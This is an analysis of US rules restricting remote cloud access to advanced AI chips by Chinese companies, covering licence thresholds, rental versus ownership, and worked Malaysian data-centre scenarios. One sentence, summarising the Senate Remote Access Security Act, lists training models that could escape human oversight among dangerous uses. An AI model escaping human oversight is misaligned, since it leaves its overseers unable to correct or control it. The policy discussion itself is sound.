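The licence requirement in § 744.24 does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which predict what a person will want to see or buy. Examples include programs that choose the next video in a social media feed or suggest products in an online shop. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as other uses of advanced chips.

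The exemption depends on the type of work, so some of a company's work can be exempt while the rest is not. ByteDance needs recommender systems for TikTok but also trains the Doubao language models. If it used half of the 36,000 chips planned for Aolani's Malaysian site to rank videos and the other half to train Doubao, the 18,000 chips used for training would still be far above the threshold. The operator would need a licence for the training and would have to know how ByteDance had divided the chips.

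BIS's reasoning is persuasive for online shops but weaker for social media. The rule is mainly about training and running advanced models with military or intelligence uses, and a shopping recommender contributes little to those uses. But BIS also cites the danger of "weaponized disinformation" to justify the rule, and a social media system that decides what millions of people see could help to spread it.

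### The five-country requirement

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips delivered there may end up with somebody else. The requirement depends on the destination, so it applies even to a Malaysian hospital with no Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

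An exclusion covers chips going to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier reports the transactions. According to Stan, the reports are monthly. Oracle can therefore receive chips for its own Malaysian data centre without a licence under this part of the rule, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. But the exclusion doesn't apply to § 744.24, so if Oracle rents those chips to ByteDance above the threshold, it needs a licence for that end use.

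How the exclusion treats an American company that only rents is less clear. Datasection's planned site near Bangkok, for example, is for a single customer based in the United States. Morrison Foerster says the exclusion covers American "ultimate consignees or end users". Under the EAR, an end user has to both receive and use an item. Datasection will receive the chips and apparently run them, so on that definition the American customer is not the end user, and Datasection's supplier needs a licence.

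It would be odd if a customer in Seattle had to receive chips to bring an operator within the exclusion, when a customer in Shenzhen can bring one under § 744.24 without receiving any. BIS could defend the difference by arguing that the five-country requirement addresses diversion, and that an American tenant can do little to stop a foreign operator from moving chips. It would still help companies if BIS said so.

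BIS threatens consequences for governments as well as companies. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, a lower status in the export control system or new licence requirements for chips.

The rule also tightens the checks on chip factories. A factory must presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless there is an accepted way to show that they are not. BIS now accepts fewer ways of showing this for chips from designers in places where a licence is required, so companies there will find it harder to design their own AI chips and have them made abroad.

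### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian-owned company in Johor received 1,000 of the faster H100s in June 2025. In September 2025 it signed a contract with a company headquartered in Shenzhen, which has since used all the chips to train language models.

The chips have an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000, which is above the threshold. The tenant is headquartered in China, and the operator knows this from its invoices. Since the service began before the rule, the operator has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. If BIS refuses, the operator will have to end the rental, bring it below the threshold or accept the risk of future export restrictions. BIS would find it hard to argue that the original sale was "for" the tenant if the operator was not already negotiating with the tenant in June.

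If the operator now orders 200 more chips for a Malaysian bank and puts them in the same building, its supplier needs a licence both because the destination is Malaysia and because the data centre has a large Chinese tenant.

**If the tenant owns the racks**, the operator is a host, and the main legal issue is the 2025 delivery. Under the headquarters rule, the supplier needed a licence for even the first chip and should have expected a refusal. If the supplier had no licence, the host may be able to rely on the May 2026 concession for bona fide operators. The host also has to meet the February deadline if supplying space and electricity counts as providing "access" to computing power. It probably doesn't, because the tenant gets access by owning the machines, but a cautious host would ask BIS.

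**The tenant is a Singapore subsidiary.** If the Shenzhen company's Singapore subsidiary rents the chips, the operator needs the same licence by the same date, because the ultimate parent is still in Shenzhen. If the subsidiary owns the racks, the headquarters rule applies to it as it would to the parent. The operator may find it harder to identify the parent, because the operator's invoices go to Singapore.

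The operator needs no licence under § 744.24 if the tenant uses the chips only to recommend products in an online shop. Its supplier still needs one for any new chips, because the data centre is in Malaysia. The operator must obtain a licence before the tenant switches the 1,000 chips to training a language model, because the rule restricts that end use. A tenant that owned the racks would have needed a licence for them even if it used them only for product recommendations.

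**If the data centre is in Texas**, no licence is needed, because the control applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country, and delivering chips to Texas is none of these. BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", but elsewhere in the document it writes of "overseas" data centres, which describes the rule's effect more accurately. The Shenzhen company could therefore do the training in Texas without applying to BIS, although the same training requires a licence in Johor.

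### How the two rules compare

BIS says the new rule is "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments. For a Chinese company using chips in a third country, the table compares the headquarters rule for the most powerful chips with § 744.24.

| | Company receives the chips | Company rents the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum quantity | One chip | More than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP |
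| Does the supplier's knowledge matter? | No, liability is strict | Yes |
| Review of applications | Presumption of denial | Case by case |
| Product recommendation | Licence required | Exempt |
| Who needs the licence | Whoever ships or transfers the chips | The supplier before delivery; the owner, operator or other transferor if the use changes later |
| Arrangements that already existed | Bona fide operators may continue "until further notice" | Licence required within 90 days |
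| Same arrangement inside the United States | No licence | No licence |

The rules for renting chips differ from the rules for buying them mainly in the minimum quantity and the review policy. When BIS relaxed its policy on H200-class chips in January 2026, it kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China (Federal Register, 2026). A Beijing company's subsidiary in Malaysia should therefore expect a refusal if it tries to buy even one B200. A Malaysian operator can rent 100 B200s to the Beijing company without a licence under § 744.24. The operator needs a licence to rent it 10,000, but has a real chance of getting one.

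ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that H200 exports get case-by-case review only if they go from the United States to China or Macau. A Chinese company therefore has a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, although the US government would find it easier to inspect them in Kuala Lumpur. Renting H200s in Kuala Lumpur also gets case-by-case review if the rental is large enough to need a licence.

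The remote-access rule is stricter than the headquarters rule in a few respects. An operator must monitor its customers for as long as it has the chips, whereas a supplier's main duty under the headquarters rule ends with a lawful delivery. One large Chinese tenant can also affect every later shipment to the building. Finally, BIS set a deadline for existing rentals but gave data centres with Chinese-owned racks an open-ended concession.

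Wiley Rein fairly concludes that the rule materially narrows BIS's earlier exemption for cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. Small rentals, recommender systems and data centres in the United States remain outside § 744.24, and a large rental can still get a licence where a purchase probably could not. Large rentals already require a licence. The proposal for equal treatment would extend that requirement to the other three cases and would presumably apply the same presumption of denial as for purchases.

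BIS appears not to have clarified the rule since publishing it, as its *News and Updates* (2026) lists nothing on the subject since the original announcement. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major consequences for a broad set of industries and encourages companies to comment, especially on the size of the threshold and how BIS will add up the computing power of linked data centres.

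## How much computing power should need a licence

A supplier needs a licence to deliver even one H100 to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Under § 744.24, however, a Malaysian operator can rent that subsidiary up to 757 of the faster version of the H100 without a licence. Renting it 758 requires one, because the total then exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

### Why access has a threshold

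The practical reason for a minimum is the number of small rentals. A student in Shanghai can rent one H100 for an afternoon for less than the price of a restaurant meal. If that rental needed a licence, BIS would spend far more on reading the application than the provider earned, and would reply long after the rental was due to end. Chip deliveries are fewer and larger, so the paperwork is a smaller burden on each.

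The other reason is that BIS says the rule restricts chips in data centres "at a computing power level" suitable for training or running advanced models, and one H100 is well short of that level. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model of December 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or 318 years on a single chip.

BIS has also set quantity limits in its rules on physical exports, but not to exempt Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule gave most countries a quota of 790 million TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips. A licence exception for small orders allowed each end user outside Country Group D:5 and Macau 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a notice to exporters, describes such quantities as "well below the amount necessary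 to train the most advanced AI models".

The remote-access threshold is less than half of that allowance, but the allowance renews every year, whereas the November 2026 rule limits what Chinese customers can use at one time. A buyer who used the full allowance every year would own 80.7 million TPP after three years.

For sales to China, BIS assesses each chip separately, but it has worried about quantity there too. It added the density test in 2023 to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted in Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023).

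### The threshold in chips and racks

The faster H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the conversion is:

**12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96**

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. Nvidia's GB200 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, and the company lists its speed as 720,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity, or 360,000 trillion without. Multiplying by the bit length gives 2,880,000 TPP per rack and 40,000 per chip:

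**12,000,000 ÷ 2,880,000 = 4.17**

Four full racks are therefore just below the threshold, and adding a fifth would exceed it. Indosat paid about $3.1 million per rack, and at that price the threshold corresponds to about $13 million of hardware.

The best-known rentals are far larger. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta were GB200 models, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post. Together they total 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold. Tencent's 15,000 B200s at Datasection total about 540 million, or 45 times the threshold, if they run at the slightly lower speed Nvidia gives for B200s in ordinary servers. The 100,000 chips in Tencent's contract with Oracle would total more than 130 times the threshold even if they were all H100s. BIS could have set the threshold several times higher and still covered all three.

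### What a cluster at the threshold could train

Developers measure a training run by the total number of operations it takes. That total is the number of chips, times their speed, times the share of that speed they achieve in practice, times the number of seconds. The share, called utilisation, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. With 760 H100s working on 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the result is:

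**760 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations**

This is a rough figure. Training partly in 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek did, can raise it, while breakdowns and poor software lower it.

DeepSeek-V3 is a useful comparison because DeepSeek published the number of chip-hours used to train it, 2.788 million. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links between chips to comply with the October 2022 controls. In 90 days, 760 chips provide about 1.64 million chip-hours, so they would need 153 days to match V3's total. That total leaves out earlier research and experiments, so developing such a model from scratch would take longer.

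DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, whose combined computing power is 2.7 times today's threshold. Renting that cluster abroad would now require a licence, but a customer could train the same model without one by renting little more than a third of the cluster for five months.

But V3 is two years old. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, puts GPT-4 and similar models from 2023 and 2024 at around 10²⁵ operations. It says the Diffusion Rule set the cutoff for frontier models at 10²⁶. A cluster at the licensing threshold would need about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶.

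Developers publish little about how much computing power went into the leading models of 2026, so the size of their clusters is a better guide. The table shows how much computing power the deployments above, and the ByteDance cluster that SemiAnalysis projected for the summer of 2026, could each provide if the user devoted every chip to one training run. It again assumes 40% utilisation for 90 days.

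| Cluster | 16-bit speed per chip (trillion operations per second) | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s, about the threshold | 989.5 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| INF Tech, 2,304 GB200 chips | 2,500 | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent at Datasection, 15,000 B200s | 2,250 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| ByteDance at Oracle, equivalent of 250,000 B300s | 2,250 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

The ByteDance cluster could perform about 750 times as much computation as a cluster at the threshold. Nobody could train a rival to the best models of 2026 from scratch on 757 H100s in any reasonable time.

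Tan makes a similar point about INF Tech, arguing that its chips could fine-tune a frontier model but were "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This is right for a model trained on the largest clusters of 2026, since INF had about a hundredth of their capacity. But the claim is too strong for older models, because INF's racks could have done more computation in 90 days than CSIS attributes to GPT-4.

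Instead of training a model from scratch, a customer can also download a strong open-weight model and either run it as it is or adapt it to a new task with a small fraction of the original computing power. DeepSeek reported that over one day in early 2025 it served all its users of V3 and a sister model with an average of about 1,800 H800s. A customer just below the threshold would have more than 40% of that capacity. BIS says it is concerned with running advanced models as well as training them, and the threshold is fairly generous for running them.

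### Which chips count together

The rule applies when access exceeds the threshold at one data centre or across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, sites are linked if a network connection, including a digital one, lets them pool hardware, divide work and copy data to one another "as a unified whole".

Suppose an operator has sites in Johor and Kuala Lumpur, and rents 400 H100s at each to the same company in Hangzhou. Each site supplies 6.3 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they supply 12.7 million. The operator needs a licence if its software treats the two sites as one pool, and probably doesn't if they share only a billing system. Many real networks fall in between. A cloud provider may copy customers' files between sites for safety without splitting training runs between them, and it is unclear whether that makes the sites a unified whole.

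It is also unclear whether the operator has to add together the computing power used by different customers. If three unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 300 H100s in one building, none comes near the threshold, but their combined 900 chips exceed it. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied "to or for an entity", which suggests a separate count for each customer. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* uses the singular too. But BIS also refers to supplying "companies", and Morrison Foerster uses the plural in its summary of the threshold.

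Counting each customer separately fits the purpose better, because three start-ups with 300 chips each cannot train the models that one company with 900 can. BIS would have to treat companies with the same ultimate parent as one customer, or a large group could rent through several subsidiaries. A combined count is easier to apply, because the operator needs only one total, but it would make a start-up's access depend on how many other Chinese customers used the same data centre.

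Neither count includes chips that a customer rents elsewhere. A company might rent 500 H100s from an operator in Thailand and 500 from an unrelated one in Japan, perhaps because neither had 1,000 available. It would have a total of 15.8 million TPP, but neither rental would need a licence under § 744.24, and neither operator would normally know about the other rental. Tan warns that customers could also deliberately spread work over several clusters to hide how much computing power they use in total.

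How much this weakens the rule depends on what the chips are used for. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and data moves far faster within a building than between countries. Two separate clusters are therefore less useful for a large training run than a single cluster of the same total size. They are about as useful as the single cluster for answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

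Splitting also becomes impractical for the largest customers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that China could have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, with a range of 680,000 to 1.46 million. Supplying a million from unconnected sites below the threshold would take more than 1,300 sites. The gap is therefore more useful to a start-up that needs 2,000 chips than to Tencent. Closing the gap would require a running total for each customer across all providers, which only BIS or another central body could keep.

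### Capacity, hours or purpose

BIS chose to measure capacity, meaning how much computing power customers can use at one time. It could instead count the chip-hours they use over a period, or look at what they do with the chips. The table applies the three measures to four invented customers. The assumed limit on chip-hours is 1.64 million H100-hours in any 12 months, the amount that 760 H100s provide in 90 days. The assumed rule on purpose requires a licence only for training.

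| Customer | Over the capacity threshold? | Over the chip-hour limit? | Restricted purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 H100s for a week, to train a speech model | Yes | No (336,000) | Yes |
| 700 H100s for a year, to train a language model | No | Yes (6.1 million) | Yes |
| 5,000 H100s for a year, to run a customer-service chatbot | Yes | Yes (43.8 million) | No |
| 100 H100s for a month, to adapt a model to satellite images | No | No (72,000) | Yes |

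The operator knows the capacity before the work begins because it appears in the contract, and an inspector can check it against the number of servers. But a capacity limit does not account for how long the chips run. At 40% utilisation, 757 H100s running for a year perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the figure CSIS gives for GPT-4, and the operator never needs a licence. If a customer rents 2,000 chips for a week, the operator needs a licence even though the chips perform less than a tenth as many operations.

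Counting chip-hours would correct this, and providers already record hours for billing. BIS would have to weight the hours by each chip's speed, because a GB200 does about as much computing in one hour as an H100 does in two and a half. The harder problem is that a customer who pays by the hour may pass the limit in the middle of a training run, when it already has a partly trained model it can copy. The provider can calculate the total for a reserved contract at signing, so a limit on hours would suit reserved contracts better than hourly rentals.

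A chip-hour limit also fits § 744.24 less well. That section applies to deliveries and to changes in how somebody uses the chips, and neither happens when the running total of chip-hours passes the limit.

Of the three measures, purpose is closest to the security concern, and it is the only one that covers the satellite project, which might matter more to a military than the chatbot. It would also spare companies that use many chips for harmless work, as BIS already does by exempting recommender systems. But Tan points out that providers would have to tell low-risk commercial use from high-risk training. A customer can switch a server between the two in minutes.

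Training a model has also become harder to distinguish from running one. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of training, a model attempts many tasks and developers adjust it according to how well it does. The chips spend most of their time producing the attempts, which is the same work as answering users.

BIS would do best to keep capacity as the main trigger for requiring a licence and add a limit on chip-hours for reserved contracts. The customer's purpose is more useful once there is a licence application, because BIS can then ask what the customer plans to do and make approval depend on the answer.

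### Is 12,000,000 too high or too low?

Supporters of equal treatment can argue that any threshold is too high, since a supplier needs a licence to deliver even one chip to the same customer. The training calculation partly supports them, because a company could reproduce V3, whose quality surprised many American observers, without its computing provider applying to BIS for a licence. Developers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold permits more capable models every year.

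Companies also adapt to fixed thresholds. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists static criteria among the weaknesses of the 2022 controls and describes companies complying with the letter of the law by staying just under the thresholds. Nvidia's H800 chip was one example. Operators may now offer Chinese customers contracts for slightly less than 12,000,000 TPP, which would be lawful.

The threshold may be too low. Thirteen million dollars of hardware is not much for a bank, a car maker or a games company, and such customers may have no interest in advanced general-purpose models. As chips get faster, it will take fewer of them to reach the threshold, so more ordinary rentals will need a licence. BIS may struggle to process the applications. Tan cites Government Accountability Office assessments that the agency is already stretched thin enforcing the rules on hardware.

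The remote-access threshold determines which rentals BIS must review, whereas the cap in the January 2026 rule limits how many chips BIS can approve for export. The rule limits licensed shipments of each H200-class chip to China and Macau to half the volume that US customers have bought. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that this could allow 850,000 H200s, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 if a similar chip from AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, is included. That is more than a thousand times the remote-access threshold, but the comparison makes the threshold look lower than it is. Every chip exported under the cap needs a licence, while rentals below the threshold need none, and BIS can approve rentals of any size above it.

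Tan suggests that BIS could examine licence applications only for clusters large enough to train frontier-scale models, and use a computing threshold to trigger audits of customers. If frontier scale means 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, the same arithmetic puts the threshold at about 32,500 H100s, or 514 million TPP. Tencent's chips at Datasection would be just above that threshold, and INF Tech's far below it. The threshold would also soon be out of date, because the largest clusters of 2026 could already do many times as much.

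Whether the present threshold is right depends mostly on how BIS decides licence applications. If it approves most commercial rentals with conditions, 12,000,000 TPP is a reasonable point at which to begin review, and a car maker faces only some paperwork and a delay. If it refuses nearly all of them, the same threshold bars Chinese companies from renting more than four GB200 racks, which is hard to justify by the danger of frontier models.

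## How far renting a chip resembles owning it

The argument for equal treatment has three steps:

1. US chip controls exist to limit how much computing power certain companies can use.
2. Renting a chip gives a company much the same computing power as owning it.
3. A rule that restricts owning chips but permits renting them therefore defeats its purpose.

Supporters in Congress tend to state their conclusion without first arguing for it. "Our export controls are only as strong as the weakest link," Mike Lawler said in *Lawler's Remote Access Security Act Passes House* (2026), a release from his office. In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office, Dave McCormick wants possession and remote access to "face equivalent scrutiny when national security risks are present". Ron Wyden calls the remote access gap "a major weakness in America's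 national security policy". BIS used similar reasoning in November 2026, when it said its new rule should stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries.

These supporters don't all want the same thing. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) wants cloud access to be "subject to the same rules as a physical shipment". McCormick's "equivalent scrutiny" is a weaker demand, because a licensing officer could examine a rental as closely as a sale and still approve it more often if it carried less risk. The three steps show at most that rentals need some restriction. To justify the same restriction as for owning, supporters also have to show that no remaining difference between the two justifies a milder rule for renting.

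The purpose of the controls is less settled than the argument assumes. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) finds it unclear whether the US government wants to cap Chinese AI capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions under which it develops. A rented chip counts as much as a bought one if the aim is a cap, but renting to Chinese companies on terms that Washington can change might work well if the aim is to shape conditions.

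### What a renter can and cannot do

For most AI work, distance from the chips makes little difference. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power as a tool of AI policy, points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a user can connect remotely to an AI chip but not to a missile. Tan considers cloud computing more than sufficient for training frontier models, analysing intelligence and meeting most commercial needs. In August 2026, The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* cited the Chinese model Kimi K3 as evidence that Chinese companies could legally use Nvidia's Blackwell chips, although President Trump had ruled out selling them to China.

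Some military uses require physical possession of the chip. Tan's examples are autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions, where a system cannot depend on a connection to a data centre in Johor. A renter also cannot resell the chip, take it apart to study it or move it to a military laboratory.

An owner can also build up a stock of chips. Heim and Egan (2023) argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a few advanced chips in China would matter little on their own, but that someone could combine them with others into a system with military uses. A renter has no chips left to combine when the contract ends. BIS therefore has a good reason to require a licence for the delivery of even one chip, but for rentals only above a minimum size. This argument has little relevance to a company that wants 10,000 chips to train a model and doesn't care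 where they are.

### Renting as a means of control

Some researchers think these differences make renting chips better for Washington than selling them. Heim and Egan argued to BIS in December 2023 that an exporter cannot directly control who uses a chip, or for what, after selling it. But a cloud provider can keep checking who its customer is, measure how much computing power the customer uses and cut off access at any time. Providers have cut off customers for their own reasons. In *Compute and the Future of US-China Relations* (Welch and Schneider 2023), Heim cites Amazon's decision to stop hosting the social network Parler.

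RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) proposes that American cloud providers buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers, so the United States would earn money from both the sale and the rent. Washington could use each rental renewal to negotiate, whereas a company that owns its chips needs new ones only every three or four years. IST likewise notes that renters are more exposed to sudden policy changes than owners.

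On this view, banning sales while allowing rentals is consistent, because it steers Chinese companies towards access that the US government can withdraw. A company that trains its best models on rented chips depends on a foreign operator, which depends on American suppliers for its next chips.

Heim and Egan therefore advised against a general ban. They wanted providers to check the identity of large customers and to refuse large amounts of computing power to companies on the Entity List. Washington would hold back wider restrictions until advanced models posed significant risks. They expected American developers to reach each new generation of models first, so the US government could discover the dangers before anyone in China had a comparable model. Tan reports a related argument that Washington can use such restrictions "only once" and would waste the opportunity by acting too early.

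This answers the charge of inconsistency better than claiming that rentals are harmless would. But it works only if someone notices the danger in time and the US government is then willing to act.

### What a cut-off cannot take back

In the 2023 interview, Heim explained why computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Two people cannot use the full power of the same chip at once, but anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it. A finished model is also easy to copy, so although a provider can cut off a customer's access to rented chips, nobody can recall a model the customer has already made with them.

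If a provider cuts off a customer after training ends, the customer still has the model, because the file is small enough to keep elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if the provider cuts off access halfway through training, the customer may have saved a partly trained version that it can finish on other chips. A cut-off can still delay the customer's next model, and that delay may be worth a lot.

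Long leases weaken the leverage further. RAND's point about renewals applies to contracts of a year or two, but Tan describes contracts of five to seven years. RAND expects an owner to replace its chips after three or four years, so a renter with a seven-year lease would have to negotiate less often than an owner.

A government can force a lease to end before it expires. But if Washington makes an operator end a seven-year contract in its second year, the operator loses five years of rent and may have to refund a large advance payment, such as Tencent's to Oracle. An operator that builds a data centre for one Chinese tenant depends on that tenant about as much as the tenant depends on the operator, so it has a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off.

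Leverage also restrains a company only if the company thinks somebody might use it. BIS left most rentals abroad unrestricted for years while Chinese companies kept training models. By September 2026 the rentals had some bargaining value, since Asia Times reported that Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to discuss whether data centres in Southeast Asia could keep serving Chinese companies.

The "only once" argument is stronger against a ban than against a licence requirement. After a ban, Chinese companies would have no rented chips left to lose. Under a licence requirement, BIS can approve a rental for a year and refuse to extend it if the customer starts working for the military. The November 2026 rule makes this possible if BIS puts time limits on its approvals.

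The case for waiting has also weakened. Heim and Egan wrote that the models of 2023 had not yet shown national security risks serious enough to justify strong restrictions. The Commerce Department's 2026 letter to Anthropic suggests that the US government now thinks some models are dangerous. If a Chinese company is close to building a comparable model on rented chips, Heim and Egan's condition for wider restrictions has largely been met.

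### Intelligence from rented chips

A company that trains models on somebody else's computers may reveal what it is doing. Tan explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners outside the United States. If a customer's rentals grew from 2,000 chips to 20,000, an analyst might infer from that alone that the customer was preparing a much larger model, months before it announced one.

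Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2024) argued against controls on American cloud providers, partly because the US government would lose strategically useful information about Chinese AI development. It suggested that providers could instead report how much computing power their Chinese customers used.

How much a provider can see of its customers' work is uncertain. Tan writes that providers generally say they do not monitor this work, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. Heim and Egan add that some providers sell "confidential computing", a service designed to make it impossible for the provider to see the work. Billing records and other technical signals can help distinguish training from everyday use, but they don't show whether a language model is meant for a bank or an army.

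The customers of most interest to an intelligence agency are also the most likely to avoid foreign clouds. CSET expected Chinese organisations doing defence work to do so because Chinese law restricts the export of sensitive data and because they would fear spying. Chinese companies' contracts with American providers, such as ByteDance's and Tencent's with Oracle, may still produce useful information. But a Chinese company that rents from an Indonesian or Japanese operator is harder to watch under a law aimed at American providers.

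Even if military users avoid foreign clouds, as CSET expects, that is only mildly reassuring, because a commercial company can train a model abroad and supply it to the military afterwards. CSET's expectation may also be too optimistic. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through clouds in third countries, although "state-linked" does not necessarily mean military, and some of them may not have succeeded.

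CSET's wider case depended on there being few rentals. In January 2024 it thought the problem was probably minimal, but accepted that Chinese companies would undermine the controls if they trained frontier models on foreign-owned chips at large scale. Contracts for tens of thousands of chips have since made the problem much larger.

Outsiders cannot judge how valuable the intelligence is, because the agencies that collect it do not publish what they learn. Collecting it is a reasonable argument for keeping some rentals going, but it does little to justify leaving them unlicensed, since BIS can make regular reports a condition of approval.

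### Three clusters in Malaysia

Suppose three data centres in Johor each hold 2,000 H100 chips. In the first, a subsidiary of a Chinese internet company owns and operates the chips. In the second, a Malaysian company owns the chips and has leased them all to the same Chinese company for seven years. In the third, a Malaysian operator rents out its chips by the hour, and the Chinese company rents all 2,000 for two months.

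The Chinese company uses each cluster to train a model that needs as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3. This takes about 58 days in each of the three buildings. The company then copies the three identical models to its own computers in Hangzhou.

| | Owned by the subsidiary | Leased for seven years | Rented by the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the work? | The subsidiary | The Malaysian owner, at the cost of years of rent | The operator, at little cost |
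| Who could move the chips to China? | The subsidiary | The Malaysian owner | The operator |
| What do an independent company's records show? | Little, unless the subsidiary uses an outside host | The tenant and the terms of the lease | The customer and its hours of use |
| What can the Chinese company do after two months? | Keep using the chips | Keep using the chips | Rent again if chips are free |
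| Licence for the Chinese company's involvement | For any number of chips, with a presumption of denial | Above the threshold, with case-by-case review | Above the threshold, with case-by-case review |

Each of the three clusters has 31.7 million TPP, well above the threshold for rentals, so all of them need a licence. However, only the owned cluster faces a presumption of denial.

Custody justifies some of that difference. The subsidiary could ship its chips to a military laboratory, while the Chinese company would need the Malaysian owner's help to do the same with leased chips. But custody had no effect on the training run, so it cannot justify treating 2,000 chips leased for seven years as much less serious than 2,000 chips sold.

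The difficulty of correcting a mistaken approval is a better guide to how closely a rental resembles ownership. If BIS approves the hourly rental and regrets it, the operator can cut off the Chinese company the same day and rent the chips to somebody else, though the company keeps the one model it trained. If BIS approves the seven-year lease and lets it run, the company could in theory repeat the training run more than 40 times. BIS could intervene earlier, but the Malaysian owner would lose most of the rent it was counting on. By this measure, the lease is closer to ownership than to an hourly rental.

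The Malaysian owner has a reason to cooperate that the Chinese subsidiary lacks, because it will want more American chips for other customers. BIS could build on this by approving long leases only if the owner can end them without penalty when a licence expires. It could also treat an exclusive lease of more than three or four years as a purchase, since the tenant would have the chips for most of their useful life. Companies would respond by signing three-year leases. That would be acceptable, because BIS could reconsider at each renewal.

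An hourly customer can move to faster chips as soon as an operator has them, an advantage over the owner of 2,000 H100s, who is stuck with the older ones. But Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Most of the contracts that matter for training will therefore fall between the hourly cluster and the seven-year lease, and BIS would need to know their length and terms to judge them.

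### Between a ban and free access

Several proposals would restrict remote access without treating it exactly like a purchase. The least restrictive would allow access but monitor it. In addition to the checks on large customers, Heim and Egan suggested that the Commerce Department collect data every six months on how much computing power American providers supply to each region. The Cloud Security Act has a similar aim. According to the House Select Committee on China, John Moolenaar describes it as requiring providers to protect national security by "simply verifying the identity of their users".

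Monitoring preserves most of the intelligence and the leverage, and it places little burden on honest customers. But the 58-day training run in Johor could begin and end between two half-yearly reports. Monitoring would have to be much faster to stop a particular model from being trained, and somebody would need the legal power to act on the findings.

**Limits on use** would let Chinese companies rent chips for some purposes and not others. The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act gives examples of dangerous uses, including surveillance that undermines human rights, offensive cyber operations, and training models that enable weapons of mass destruction or escape human oversight. These concerns are sensible, but a provider that rents out bare servers would seldom know whether a customer was using them in these ways.

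A provider can limit use more easily when it runs the finished model itself and can see users' queries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes controls of this kind on who may run queries, which queries they may run and how many. A Chinese company that rents bare servers to train its own model would avoid these controls.

BIS could instead require licences only for large training runs. Heim and Egan supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for customer checks. They calculated that this much computation would take at least 48,000 H100s for 60 days and cost at least $350 million at 2023 prices. Almost no ordinary customer would reach that threshold. But members of an IST working group thought it might have to be ten times lower if somebody could divide a sensitive job among about ten clusters.

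A threshold one-tenth as high would be about 4,800 H100s, or 76 million TPP. That is still more than six times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, so BIS already requires licences for far smaller rentals than this approach would. IST's members also warned that tracking work that customers split up could mean comparing their behaviour across accounts, which would intrude on the privacy of researchers and start-ups doing nothing wrong.

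The IST group also discussed a "tiered cloud", in which the newest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, would face strict checks and limits on location while older ones remained widely available. The group considered this "quite doable" for data centres abroad, because BIS can attach the conditions to the export of the chips, but more complicated for those in the United States. Providers could easily follow a list of chips, but the list would be a rough measure of danger, because a customer could make up much of the difference in speed by renting two or three H100s for each Blackwell chip it could not get.

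Combining controls would cover more of these gaps. Chatham House recommends thresholds for training, controls on the use of finished models and checks on who gets access through the cloud, arguing that evading all three is much harder than evading one or two. It adds that this requires countries to cooperate. Otherwise a customer that fails the checks in one country can look for an operator elsewhere that doesn't carry them out.

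## What cutting off rented chips would change

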